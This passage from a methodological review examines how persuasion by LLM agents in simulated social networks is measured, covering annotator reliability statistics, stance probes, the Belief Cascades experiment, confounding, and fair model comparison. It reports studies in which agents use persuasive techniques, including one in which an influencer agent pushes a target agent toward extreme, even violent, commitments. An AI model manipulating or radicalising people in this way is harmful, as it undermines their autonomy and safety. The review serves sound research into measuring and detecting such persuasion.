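Even a high rate means little without a baseline. Poungpeth and colleagues simulated conversations in which people asked chatbots about topics such as marketing, politics and mental health. Nobody had told the chatbots to persuade, but the annotator found at least one technique in 7,654 of their 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 human comments on the same topics from Reddit. Bao reports that most messages in the election had at least one tag, but this may only reflect how language models normally write. A control run that kept the same agents and platform but removed the candidates and the vote could settle the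 question.

A study that compares models should also give them the same personas. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) found in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models’ Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* that changing Llama 3's persona substantially changed how persuasive its language was, even when it was only paraphrasing a text. In *ElecTwit*, each model played an average of two voters per run, with random personas. A model assigned two fiery extroverts could therefore look more rhetorical than one assigned two quiet moderates.

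The number of different techniques is an even weaker measure than the number of tags, because a technique counts as present if the annotator finds it just once. Idziejczak and colleagues found 22 of their 25 techniques in the game. Bao reports all 25 and presents this as a wider range than earlier work had found, although information overload, which is hard to achieve in 280 characters, was missing from the group with different seeds. An annotator that wrongly reported a technique in one message per thousand would report it about 43 times in the election study's 43,037 messages, even if no agent ever used it.

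### Measuring agreement with people

To find out how often the annotator is wrong, researchers need people to tag some of the same posts without seeing its tags. At least two people should do this independently, since their disagreements show how clear the definitions are. The researchers can then compare the annotator's tags with the people's tags for each technique.

Suppose a person and an LLM annotator both look for appeals to emotion in 100 posts:

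| | Annotator: yes | Annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: yes | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Person: no | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 80 posts, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. If each had tagged 60 posts at random, both would say yes 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and no 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, for a total of 52%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

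$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. Some studies use Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works with more than two annotators. Idziejczak and colleagues compared their tagger with human annotators on 11 games with 509 tags and got an alpha of 0.56.

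Kappa is unreliable for rare techniques. Suppose the person and the annotator each find two cases of self-deprecation in 100 posts, but in different posts. They agree on the 96 posts that neither tagged, yet kappa is about −0.02. If neither finds any cases, kappa is undefined because expected agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion in spoken conversations with AI, had the same problem and reported PABAK alongside kappa. When there are two possible answers, PABAK is $2p_o - 1$. For sycophancy, the human coder and the model agreed 94.7% of the time, with a PABAK of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.64. But PABAK is misleading in the self-deprecation example, where it is 0.92 even though the two annotators never agreed on a single case of it.

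Reporting precision and recall is more informative. Precision is the share of the annotator's tags that people confirm, and recall is the share of people's tags that the annotator finds. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) gives both for each technique, along with agreement among people, among three models, and between the people and the models. For social proof, which means pointing to what other people do, the models' precision was 0.75 and their recall 1, with a kappa of 0.85 on 75 items.

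These figures fit only one set of counts: three posts that both people and models tagged, one that only the models tagged, and 71 that neither did. If the models had missed one of the three, kappa would have fallen to 0.65. A high kappa can therefore depend on a few posts, so researchers studying a rare technique should add more posts likely to contain it to the validation sample.

### What validation has found

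Poungpeth and colleagues had two experts tag 53 chatbot replies for persuasive techniques. The experts' kappa was 0.85 with all techniques pooled but averaged only 0.60 across individual techniques, so they agreed less on some of the less common ones. The researchers then tried three annotator models, each with two versions of the prompt and three temperatures.

GPT-5 mini assigned more persuasion tags than the experts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned fewer. A study that switched from one model to the other could therefore report a large change in the amount of persuasion even if the posts stayed the same. Poungpeth and colleagues responded by asking for up to three prominent techniques, and counted a tag as correct if either expert had used it.

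The best version of the annotator, which used Gemini, scored 98.1% on accuracy and 58.3% on precision, both calculated over its top three tags. It almost always identified at least one technique correctly, but many of its tags were wrong. Some of those errors may come from replies with fewer than three techniques, where three tags can't all be right. Both scores may also be too high, because the researchers used the same expert-tagged replies to choose the best of 18 set-ups.

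People also find some techniques hard to identify. For *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) trained a separate detector for each of six propaganda techniques and had three experts label 200 articles written by Llama 3.1. The experts agreed well on flag-waving, loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear, but less well on exaggeration and on "doubt", which means questioning someone's credibility. The doubt detector agreed poorly with the experts, so Jose and colleagues left that technique out of their results. The same rule makes sense for a list of 25 techniques, because a study with 12 reliable tags is more useful than one with 25 of unknown quality.

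Tagging the posts with a second annotator model is an easy further check. Petrova and colleagues used three models from different developers to tag all 10,600 messages from persuaders in 1,017 conversations about donating to charity. The prompt offered 41 persuasion strategies, plus labels for ordinary remarks such as greetings. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, and all three assigned the same label to only 34.1% of messages. One model tagged guilt in 104 conversations, another in 35 and the third in 36, but all three tagged it in only 16 of the same conversations.

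Agreement between models doesn't establish that they are right, because they may share a mistake. In the charity study, one expert also reviewed 100 labels and accepted 84. That figure may overstate how accurate the labels are, since a reviewer who sees a plausible label may accept it without thinking of a better one. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that independent, blind tagging by several people would have been a stronger test.

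### Errors that favour one model

The annotator in the kappa example mislabeled 20 posts but still got the overall rate exactly right, because it missed ten appeals to emotion and reported ten that weren't there. Such errors might not cancel out when a study compares two models.

Suppose two persuaders both appeal to emotion in 40% of their posts. The annotator never tags an appeal that isn't there, but it catches 90% of the first persuader's appeals and only 70% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more subtly. The measured rates will be 36% and 28%. With 2,000 posts from each persuader, this difference would be highly significant on a standard test. Collecting more posts would make the researcher more confident in the false difference.

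Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often annotation errors lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 annotation tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, most often by missing a real difference. Labels from small models led to a wrong conclusion about half the time. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but high accuracy on a task did not remove the risk in this study.

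The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on classifying ideology or how a text frames an issue. Many persuasion techniques seem closer to framing than to humour. Error rates were highest, approaching 70%, for results near the threshold of statistical significance.

Researchers can also get the result they want through their choice of annotator and prompt. By picking among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the annotator and prompt before looking at the results, then reporting the results for every alternative they tried.

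Human labels gave the best protection against false discoveries. Tests based on 100 human labels had a false positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and LLM labels without a statistical correction. However, tests on a sample of 100 posts will miss many real but modest differences. Corrections that combine the two kinds of label also reduced false positives, but they made tests miss more real effects.

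When a study compares persuader models, the validation sample should include enough posts from each model to calculate precision and recall separately. The annotator should preferably not be one of the models under test, since it may recognise its own style more or less easily than another model's. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used GPT-5.1 as the annotator because it was not among the eight models they studied, and they checked its labels against those of people and a second model. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash tagged the replies of five models, including itself.

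Bao reports no human labels, agreement figure, second annotator or variation of the annotator's prompt, and lists evaluation by LLMs alone as a limitation. Bao also doesn't name the annotator model, so readers can't tell whether the same model played some of the voters. Comments made up 84% of the messages, but the description doesn't make clear whether the annotator saw the thread around each one. The check by Idziejczak and colleagues doesn't show whether Bao's labels are accurate, because it tested their own tagger on conversations from a different setting.

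In *ElecTwit*, agents often appeal to credibility, emotion and logic, and rarely use self-deprecation. This broad pattern could well hold up under a proper check, but small differences between models are much less likely to.

### Scoring posts by predicted engagement

Researchers can also estimate how many likes a post would get, without identifying its techniques. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) built an early benchmark on this idea, PersuasionBench, in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. They searched millions of company tweets for pairs from the same account, posted within 45 days of each other, with similar content but very different numbers of likes. Because the account and period were roughly the same, the wording might explain some of the difference.

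The benchmark had 1.57 million pairs and two main kinds of task. In one, a model had to predict which tweet in a pair got more likes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 57% of the time without examples and 62% with ten. A much smaller model that Singh and colleagues trained on such data was right 81% of the time.

In the other, a model rewrote the less popular tweet to make it more engaging. A language model called the Oracle then judged which version would do better, since nobody posted the rewrites. Singh and colleagues had trained the Oracle on the whole dataset, including the test pairs, but it still chose the wrong tweet in about 18% of a random set of pairs. The Oracle was also closely related to their own rewriting model, which had been trained on much of the same data. When it preferred that model's tweets to GPT-4o's, the reason may have been that both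 models had learned similar patterns for what makes a tweet popular.

Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025) give conflicting figures for how often GPT-4o loses to the best human persuader. In the abstract of the conference version, they write that it loses only 36% of contests, but in the introduction they give the human a 64% chance of winning, which would mean that GPT-4o loses 64%. The 2024 ratings support the introduction, since the more popular human tweets scored higher than GPT-4o's on every rewriting task.

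Unlike tags, the likes in engagement data came from real people, but a like is a poor sign of persuasion. Someone who already loves a brand may like its tweet without changing their mind, and people who are persuaded by a tweet may not react to it at all. Replies are also a poor sign. In *ElecTwit*, candidates received many replies but few likes, and agents interacted more often with agents whose backgrounds differed from their own, so a score based on replies would have rewarded candidates for starting arguments.

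### From rhetoric to effect

With reliable tags, researchers can describe how a model argues and how its style changes with the situation. Poungpeth and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 used appeals to logic 9 percentage points more often than the five-model average, while Qwen3 used positive emotion 11 points more often. When told to persuade, the models used framing 18 points more often and almost stopped asking questions that invite the user to reflect. Platforms can use results like these to help recognise campaign accounts, and developers can use them to detect that a new model has become pushier.

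Poungpeth and colleagues also warn that a message can use a persuasive technique without being persuasive. In *Among Them*, models with more tagged phrases tended to win slightly less often, with a correlation of −0.24. Chen and colleagues tagged a sample of ChangeMyView replies, exactly half of which had changed the poster's mind. Replies that combined reasoning, emotion and credibility did only a little better, succeeding 57% of the time. Length may explain some of this advantage, since longer replies succeeded more often and have more room for all three.

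The charity conversations provide a harder test, because people were deciding whether to give away their own money. Petrova and colleagues tried to use the categories of technique in the persuader's messages to predict who would donate. The pseudo-R² was about 0.015, on a scale where 0 means the predictors don't help and 1 means they predict perfectly. It was similarly low whichever of the three annotators' labels they used.

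Appeals to guilt did stand out. People donated in 32.7% of the conversations with such an appeal and in 56.0% of those without one, and the difference was about as large with the other two annotators' labels. But persuaders may have turned to guilt because they noticed that someone was about to refuse, so the difference doesn't show that guilt backfires. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since 45.9% of people donated when guilt first appeared early in a conversation, compared with 15.6% when it first appeared late.

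Better tagging can't solve this problem, because the persuaders chose their techniques in response to the people they were talking to. Agents in a simulated network can do the same, since they read the replies to their posts before writing more. To learn whether guilt persuades, a researcher has to assign it at random, for example by telling half of the persuader agents to use it and the other half to avoid it, and then measure the stances of the agents that read their posts.

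## Measuring whether the audience agents moved, and what moved them

To check whether a campaign changed an audience agent, researchers can record its final vote, ask it for a rating, score a stance probe, count its likes and shares, or ask whether it endorses a particular message. The same run can look like a success on one measure and a failure on another.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
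|---|---|---|
| Final vote | The side an agent picks at the end | Any movement that doesn't change the choice |
| Self-reported rating | The number an agent writes when asked | Small shifts, and hesitation between two answers |
| Stance probe scored from token probabilities | How a model spreads probability over the possible answers | Whether the agent would act on its stance |
| Likes and shares | Visible reactions to posts | Silent changes, and whether the agent already agreed |
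| Endorsement | Support for one message | Whether the agent's stance on the issue changed |

Suppose one agent's stance on a candidate rises from 0.48 to 0.52 and another's rises from 0.55 to 0.95. If agents vote for the candidate when their stance is above 0.5, only the first agent's vote changes, even though its stance moved a tenth as far as the second's.

The method a researcher uses to extract answers from a model also affects how consistent those answers are. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods using 32 million simulated survey answers, most of them about how people voted. The researchers reordered the answer options and replaced their text with letters, then checked whether each simulated person still gave the same answer. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of answers.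 For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.74 when the program forced the model to write out one valid option. It was 0.27 when the program read the probabilities of the first word in the model's reply, and 0.53 when it limited that word to valid answers.

### Reading a stance from token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A stance probe can use these probabilities instead of the single answer the model would write. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, the probe gives an agent a statement and seven options, from A (strongly disagree) to G (strongly agree), and asks for one letter. The program takes the probabilities of the seven letters, rescales them to add up to 1, and calculates the stance:

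$$b = \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k\,\frac{k-1}{6}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$, so $b$ runs from 0 to 1. The table gives invented probabilities for one agent before and after it reads a post.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.625 |
| After | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.708 |

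The first stance is (0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.05 × 6) / 6 = 0.625. The most likely answer is E both times, so a researcher who recorded only that answer would see no change, but the probe measures a rise of 0.083.

Averaging also hides how an agent's probability is spread across the answers. An agent has a stance of 0.5 if it is certain to answer "neutral", if it is equally likely to pick either extreme, or if all seven answers are equally likely. Entropy, which measures this spread, is 0, 1 and 2.81 bits in the three cases. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) measured both stance and entropy while pairs of agents discussed 12 statements. Llama 3.1's neutral averages mostly came from probability spread over several answers, whereas GPT-4o-mini's came from neutral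 answers. Agents with higher entropy also tended to have more variable stance shifts in the next round.

Entropy is not a direct measure of doubt. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues against treating the probability of a response as a model's confidence in it, because a model optimized for accuracy should always give its best answer, even when that answer is uncertain.

The probabilities of the answer letters can also be misleading. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two reasons. The model may be likely to begin with a phrase such as "I believe the answer is", which leaves little probability for the letters, or it may begin with "A" as an ordinary English word. Rescaling hides the first problem, because letters that share 2% of the probability look the same afterward as letters that share 98%. Researchers should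 therefore save the original probabilities, as the *Belief Cascades* simulator does.

Some models also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Brockers and colleagues detected this by asking about each statement and its negation. If an agent scores 0.7 on "the city should ban cars" and 0.5 on "the city should not ban cars", its stance corrected for agreement is (0.7 + 1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.6. In their experiments, Llama 3.1 had a strong tendency to agree, GPT-4o-mini had almost none, and Qwen2.5 tended to disagree. The *Belief Cascades* probe uses only the original statement. A constant tendency to agree would cancel out when researchers calculate a change in stance, but it would still distort which agents count as supporters or opponents.

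### The *Belief Cascades* experiment

The experiment uses only the connections from five real Twitter follower graphs, each with 18 to 42 accounts. Each graph is an ego network, made up of the accounts around one user and the connections among them. Four of the graphs have between 10% and 26% of the possible connections, and the fifth has 65%.

Each run concerns one of 55 policy statements, such as a proposal to ban private cars from city centres. In every run, a persuader argues for the statement from the most-followed account. In half of the runs, a second persuader argues against it from a relatively distant account. The first persuader's stance stays at 1 and the second's at 0. A single model (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro) plays every agent in a run.

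The audience agents' starting stances depend on their place in the graph. The program scores each agent's closeness to a persuader with Personalized PageRank, which can be pictured as a random walk along the connections that keeps jumping back to the persuader. Agents that the walk visits more often get higher scores. With one persuader, the program rescales the scores so that the closest agent starts at 0.9 and the farthest at 0.1. With a supporter and an opponent, an agent's starting stance is its score for the supporter divided by the sum of its two scores. For example, an agent that scores 0.06 for the supporter and 0.02 for the opponent starts at 0.75.

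In each of the ten rounds, the persuaders act first. The audience agents then read feeds drawn from a snapshot and choose among nine actions, such as commenting, reposting and following. A feed holds up to ten posts, each with up to ten recent replies or reposts. Posts from followed accounts are always eligible, and any other post has a 30% chance. The probe comes last, and its prompt includes the agent's persona, the posts it has seen and its recent actions.

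Before the simulations, the researchers used the same probe to measure each model's prior for every statement. The priors averaged around 2 on a 1-to-7 scale for statements about cultural norms, such as whether children should always defer to their parents, and around 6 for statements about social values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty.

### Where the stances went

With one persuader, average stances generally moved away from the model prior and toward the persuader's position. On GPT-4o, 53.4% of audience agents raised their stance by at least 0.10 and ended at 0.6 or higher. With two persuaders, average stances ended much closer to the prior, and the share of GPT-4o agents that ended at 0.4 or lower grew from 4.5% to 25.5%.

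One would expect a return to the prior if the campaigns roughly cancelled out and the model's own tendency determined the outcome. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found such a tendency in discussions among 30 agents with no designated persuader. They fitted variants of DeGroot's averaging formula to the agents' stances on climate change, vaccines and gun control. Adding a pull toward one fixed stance for each model and topic reduced the error in predicting the average stance by up to 88%. Some of the best predictions came from formulas that ignored the agents' neighbours.

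For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the fitted formula was approximately:

$$z_{\text{next}} = 0.669\,z + 0.004\,\bar z + 0.038\,z_0 + 0.289 \times 0.851$$

Here $z$ is an agent's current stance on a scale from −1 to 1, $\bar z$ is its neighbours' average and $z_0$ is its starting stance. If all three are −0.5, the next stance is about −0.11. So the formula predicts that an agent surrounded by like-minded neighbours will give up most of its opposition in one step, even though nobody has argued against it.

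Probine and colleagues calculated stance by comparing each post with one reference text for the position and one against it. The pull may therefore partly reflect how the models write, and they don't treat it as a pure measure of the model prior. But Brockers and colleagues, who used a probe, also found that a pull toward a model's default stance explained more of the movement than any other single factor. The other agent's opinion mattered relatively more in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1, the two models whose stances moved least.

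*Belief Cascades* also reports that density has opposite effects in the two set-ups. The table gives the percentage of agents whose stance rose by at least 0.10, as a range across the four models.

| | Densest graph | Four sparser graphs |
|---|---|---|
| One persuader | 22–52% | 69–83% |
| Two persuaders | 49–68% | 37–55% |

The paper's explanation is that chatter drowns out a lone persuader in a dense network, whereas with two persuaders the many connections reinforce whichever side takes the lead. But in the one-persuader condition, nearly all the agents in the densest graph already agreed somewhat or strongly at the start, so their agreement had little room to rise. In the other graphs, many more agents started near the bottom of the scale. The experiment also included only one very dense graph, so another peculiarity of that graph could have produced the same pattern.

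The personas create another problem. Each one includes a sentence describing the agent's stance, which the program chooses based on the agent's assigned number. In runs with one persuader, the program describes every agent below 0.3 as having "no strong opinion yet", and it never tells an agent that it disagrees. An agent assigned 0.1 would probably answer close to 0.5 before any persuasion. The simulator probes agents before round 1, but the reported starting stances appear to be the assigned numbers. If so, some of the rise under a single persuader comes from the mismatch between the assigned number and the sentence in the persona.

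A smaller test somewhat supports this suspicion. On four of the statements, GPT-4o's average stance with one persuader rose by only 0.056 between rounds 1 and 10, and GPT-4.1's by 0.049. Much of the movement in the main experiment may therefore have happened by the time of the first probe, either because of the mismatch or because the persuader's first post had a large effect.

It is also easy to read too much into some labels for individual paths. The paper calls a path a "tug of war" if the agent starts near neutral and its stance changes direction at least twice, unless the changes are tiny or one step dominates. With two persuaders, 57.8% of GPT-4o agents meet this definition, about three times the share with one persuader. But an agent whose stance moved up or down at random in each of the ten rounds would change direction at least twice 98% of the time. The two-persuader runs also had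 more agents starting near neutral, which raises the share further.

### Tracing shifts to exposures

To study what moved the agents, the researchers used the exposure log, which also records the persuader whose message each post carried. An exposure is direct if the agent sees the persuader's own post, and relayed if the message arrives through another audience agent currently on that persuader's side.

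The researchers then fitted a linear regression to the change in each agent's stance in each round:

$$\Delta b_{i,t} = \alpha + \sum_c \beta_c\, x_{i,t,c} + \epsilon_{i,t}$$

$x_{i,t,c}$ is the number of times agent $i$ was exposed through channel $c$ in round $t$. The coefficient $\beta_c$ is the change in stance associated with one more exposure through that channel when the other counts stay the same. The constant $\alpha$ is the predicted change with no exposures, and $\epsilon_{i,t}$ is the part of the change that the regression leaves unexplained.

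| Exposure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two persuaders** | | | | |
| Direct, supporter | +0.0055 | +0.0042 | +0.0025 | +0.0031 |
| Direct, opponent | −0.0069 | −0.0055 | −0.0037 | −0.0050 |
| Relayed, supporter | −0.0003 | +0.0004 | +0.0005 | +0.0002 |
| Relayed, opponent | −0.0017 | −0.0022 | −0.0004 | −0.0053 |
| **One persuader** | | | | |
| Direct | 0.0000 | +0.0007 | −0.0002 | −0.0007 |
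| Relayed | −0.0005 | +0.0001 | −0.0004 | −0.0002 |

With two persuaders, direct exposure to a persuader's posts is associated with movement toward that persuader's position in all four models and all 11 policy areas. The shift per exposure is tiny, but an agent sees about 50 posts from each side during a run. The paper estimates that these add up to a shift of 0.16 to 0.26 toward the supporter and 0.22 to 0.32 toward the opponent, so the two largely offset each other. For example, a GPT-4o agent that sees five posts from each side in one round has a predicted shift of 5 × 0.0055 − 5 × 0.0069 = −0.007, before adding the constant.

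Relayed exposures usually have much smaller coefficients than direct ones, except in Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the opponent's relayed messages are associated with as large a shift as its direct messages. The relayed results are also less stable. The negative coefficient for the opponent's relayed messages loses significance when the researchers adjust for graph and topic, but becomes significant again when they also adjust for the agent's previous stance.

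With one persuader, the coefficients are close to zero and their signs differ between models, even though a large share of agents moved toward the persuader. Most of the movement may have happened in the first round, in which case the number of later exposures would predict little. Or something other than exposure to the persuader may have caused the movement.

### From association to cause

*Belief Cascades* treats its coefficients as associations because the researchers didn't assign exposures at random. Suppose an agent that is already warming to a car ban follows the persuader, sees three more of the persuader's posts in the next round, and warms a little further. The regression attributes this further shift to the posts, although the agent might have moved without them. The snapshot ensures that exposure comes before the measured change, but it doesn't rule out that the agent was already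 moving in that direction.

This problem is well known in research on human networks. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that influence between friends is generally hard to distinguish from homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured. Both then gain weight because of their injuries, which can look like influence. The paper adds that connected people often share an environment that affects them both.

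The simulation derives starting stances from graph position, which creates a similar confound. Agents near the opponent start out opposed, as do their neighbours, and are well placed to receive the opponent's messages. Adjusting for previous stance helps, but it can't fully separate the effect of graph position from that of opinion, because the design never varies one without the other. Researchers could separate them by shuffling the same starting stances among the agents before each run.

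The smaller test on four statements comes closer to an intervention, because the researchers negated the persuader's opening statement while keeping the graph and the agents the same. With two persuaders, the average shift between rounds 1 and 10 changed direction for both models. With one persuader, it changed direction for GPT-4.1, but the average for GPT-4o still rose slightly, by 0.008. What the persuader says seems to matter as well as the graph, though the test used only two graphs and one run per condition.

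Randomising exposure would provide much stronger evidence. Whenever a persuader's post is about to enter a feed, the program could flip a coin and, on tails, replace it with a post of similar length on another topic. If stances rise on average by 0.012 among agents that see the persuader's post and by 0.004 among those that see the replacement, the estimated treatment effect is 0.008. Some agents in the second group may still meet the argument through a neighbour, which would make this estimate too low. To measure the effect on the whole network, researchers also need to randomise entire runs.

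Some of those runs should have no persuader. *Belief Cascades* compares runs with one persuader to runs with two, but includes no runs without one. Suppose the average stance rises from 0.45 to 0.62 with a persuader, and from 0.45 to 0.57 when an ordinary agent takes over the same account. The persuader then accounts for 0.05 of the 0.17 rise. The rest could come from the model prior, the persona's wording or conversation among the audience. A fixed-stance control like Burmester's would then separate the effect of the persuader's rhetoric from the effect of its refusal to change its stance.

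Even an effect found in a randomised experiment might not last. The *Belief Cascades* probe includes the posts in its prompt, so an agent may just be echoing them. The paper argues that a feed containing both persuaders guards against this, but that argument doesn't apply when there is only one persuader. Researchers could check for this by repeating the probe a few rounds later, after unrelated posts have replaced the persuader's.

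### Plans, posts and silent shifts

Each agent wrote down a plan before it acted, so the researchers could compare what persuaders intended with what they posted. They used GPT-5 mini to tag both for six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocity, commitment, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. Only 72.7% of the planned principles appeared in the messages. Social proof dropped the most, from 84.8% of plans to 49.6% of messages. The persuaders didn't make up for the missing principles through likes, reposts or follows. Measuring persuasion from an agent's plans will therefore overstate how much of it the audience reads.

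Audience agents softened their position in 12.4% of their messages, but stated a reversal in only 0.18% and a hardening in 0.11%. By rounds 2 and 3, 94% of their messages shared at least one principle with an earlier message from a persuader. The paper calls this mirroring, but much of the overlap could be accidental, because the six categories are broad and each message has several tags.

How often audience agents like and repost depends heavily on the model. With one persuader, likes made up 76–80% of the actions of GPT-4.1's audience agents, whether or not they had seen the persuader's own posts. With GPT-4o, comments made up 49% of actions among agents that had seen those posts and 43% among agents that had not, while reposts made up 5% and 13%. A researcher who measured persuasion by reposts would conclude from the GPT-4o results that direct contact with the persuader backfired.

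### Pushing an agent to extremes

Persuasion can also make an agent more extreme without changing its side. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, studied this in conversations between two agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. The target agent played one of 3,309 people described in the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of US adults. The influencer agent first identified a belief that mattered to the target. The target also picked the belief that resonated with it least from a list of ten trivial ones, such as that tea is more relaxing than coffee.

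In separate 30-turn conversations, the influencer tried to make the target more extreme about the important belief, which Seckin and colleagues call "resonance", or the trivial one, which they call "persuasion". In matched controls, it discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the target rated:

- the importance of the belief
- its feelings toward supporters and opponents
- the money it would give each month
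- the hours it would spend on the belief each week
- its willingness to join a protest that might turn violent
- its willingness to go to war

The program kept these questions out of the conversation history, so that answering them couldn't affect later turns.

To compare the two conditions, Seckin and colleagues calculated a difference in differences:

$$\Delta = (R_{\text{push}} - R_{\text{neutral}}) - (P_{\text{push}} - P_{\text{neutral}})$$

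Here $R$ is the average rating for the important belief and $P$ for the trivial one. If pushing raises importance from 4.0 to 4.6 for the important belief and from 2.6 to 2.9 for the trivial one, $\Delta$ is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The influencer made targets more extreme than the controls on all six measures in both conditions, and the effect was larger for important beliefs. Seckin and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen3 8B.

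The study's matched controls are a clear advantage over *Belief Cascades*, but three of its features make the results harder to interpret. First, $\Delta$ was positive from the start of the conversations. Seckin and colleagues attribute this to the target's stronger initial attachment to the important belief, but subtracting the control should have removed the effect of that attachment. The growth in $\Delta$ over the conversations is therefore better evidence than its size.

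Second, the influencer's instructions overlap with the questionnaire. They specify a feeling of 100 toward supporters and 0 toward opponents, and a willingness to spend 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month. The control influencer has feelings of 50 toward both groups and spends nothing. If these numbers come up in conversation, the target can copy them. Seckin and colleagues tested for a general rise in ratings by asking about other beliefs. Ratings rose for a belief related to the important one and stayed low for the trivial one. However, some of the related beliefs nearly paraphrased the important ones. For example, one target's important belief was that satisfying jobs matter greatly for well-being, and the related belief was that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness.

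Third, the answers depend on how the target understands the question. Some targets mixed up supporters and opponents. Others replied that they were AI models without feelings or money, which happened in 6–8% of answers by the end of the conversations about important beliefs. Rewording the question about war changed the results. Seckin and colleagues found that removing the replies about being an AI didn't change the overall pattern, and they state that the study is not meant to show how vulnerable people are to radicalisation.

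### Endorsing a message

Researchers can also show an agent a post and ask whether the agent would endorse it. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models this way, using 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. People had tagged half of the texts as containing one of four persuasion techniques: slogans, name-calling, loaded language, or appeals to fear or prejudice. The models played a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse each text. The table gives the average ratings estimated by a statistical model.

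| Persona | Tweets without a technique | Tweets with one | News without a technique | News with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 | 3.18 | 3.05 |
| Left-leaning | 3.36 | 2.41 | 3.15 | 3.04 |
| Right-leaning | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.39 | 3.55 |

The model rated tweets that used a technique much lower than tweets that didn't, except when it played a right-leaning user. But the two groups of tweets may also differ in what they claim. Their topics included "Ukrainian Nazis" and "Donbass Genocide", and a model may reject claims about these however they are worded. To isolate the technique's effect, researchers would need to write the same claim with and without it.

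Individual ratings were also unstable. When Antelmi and colleagues reworded the question and reversed the scale, a tweet's rating, converted back to the original scale, changed by 1.05 points on average. That is larger than the typical user's 0.81-point gap between tweets with and without a technique. The broad patterns held because averages over thousands of texts are steadier than single ratings. But the rating of any one post is a weak basis for deciding whether an agent supports it.

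Antelmi and colleagues state that endorsement doesn't measure belief change, successful persuasion or sharing. An agent may endorse a post because it already agreed with it, and the study can't rule this out because it didn't measure agreement beforehand. To test whether the post persuaded the agent, researchers can ask the agent about the post's underlying claim before and after it reads the post, and compare the change with that of agents that read an unrelated post.

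## Comparing models fairly

One model is more persuasive than another if it moves an audience further under the same conditions. On a simulated platform, many conditions can differ without anyone noticing, and some of them can affect the audience more than the choice of model does.

| Condition | How to equalise it |
|---|---|
| Role | Compare candidates with candidates and voters with voters, under the same instructions |
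| Side | Have every model argue both for and against |
| Persona | Give every model the same personas in turn |
| Posts | Cap their number and length, or use scores that allow for both |
| Audience | Use one audience model against every persuader, then repeat with another |
| Topic | Use the same topics for every model, and enough of them to see whether the order holds |
| Annotator | Choose one from a developer with no model in the comparison, and check it against people |

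The side a model argues can decide the result by itself. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued with simulated people played by a language model. One simulated person's belief that felons should regain the right to vote rose from 0.01 to 0.93 after GPT-5 argued for the proposal, while another's stayed at 0.99 after GPT-5 argued against it. If a different model had argued each side, the one arguing in favor would have looked much more persuasive. This kind of gap could arise if the audience model is pulled toward its own prior view of the topic.

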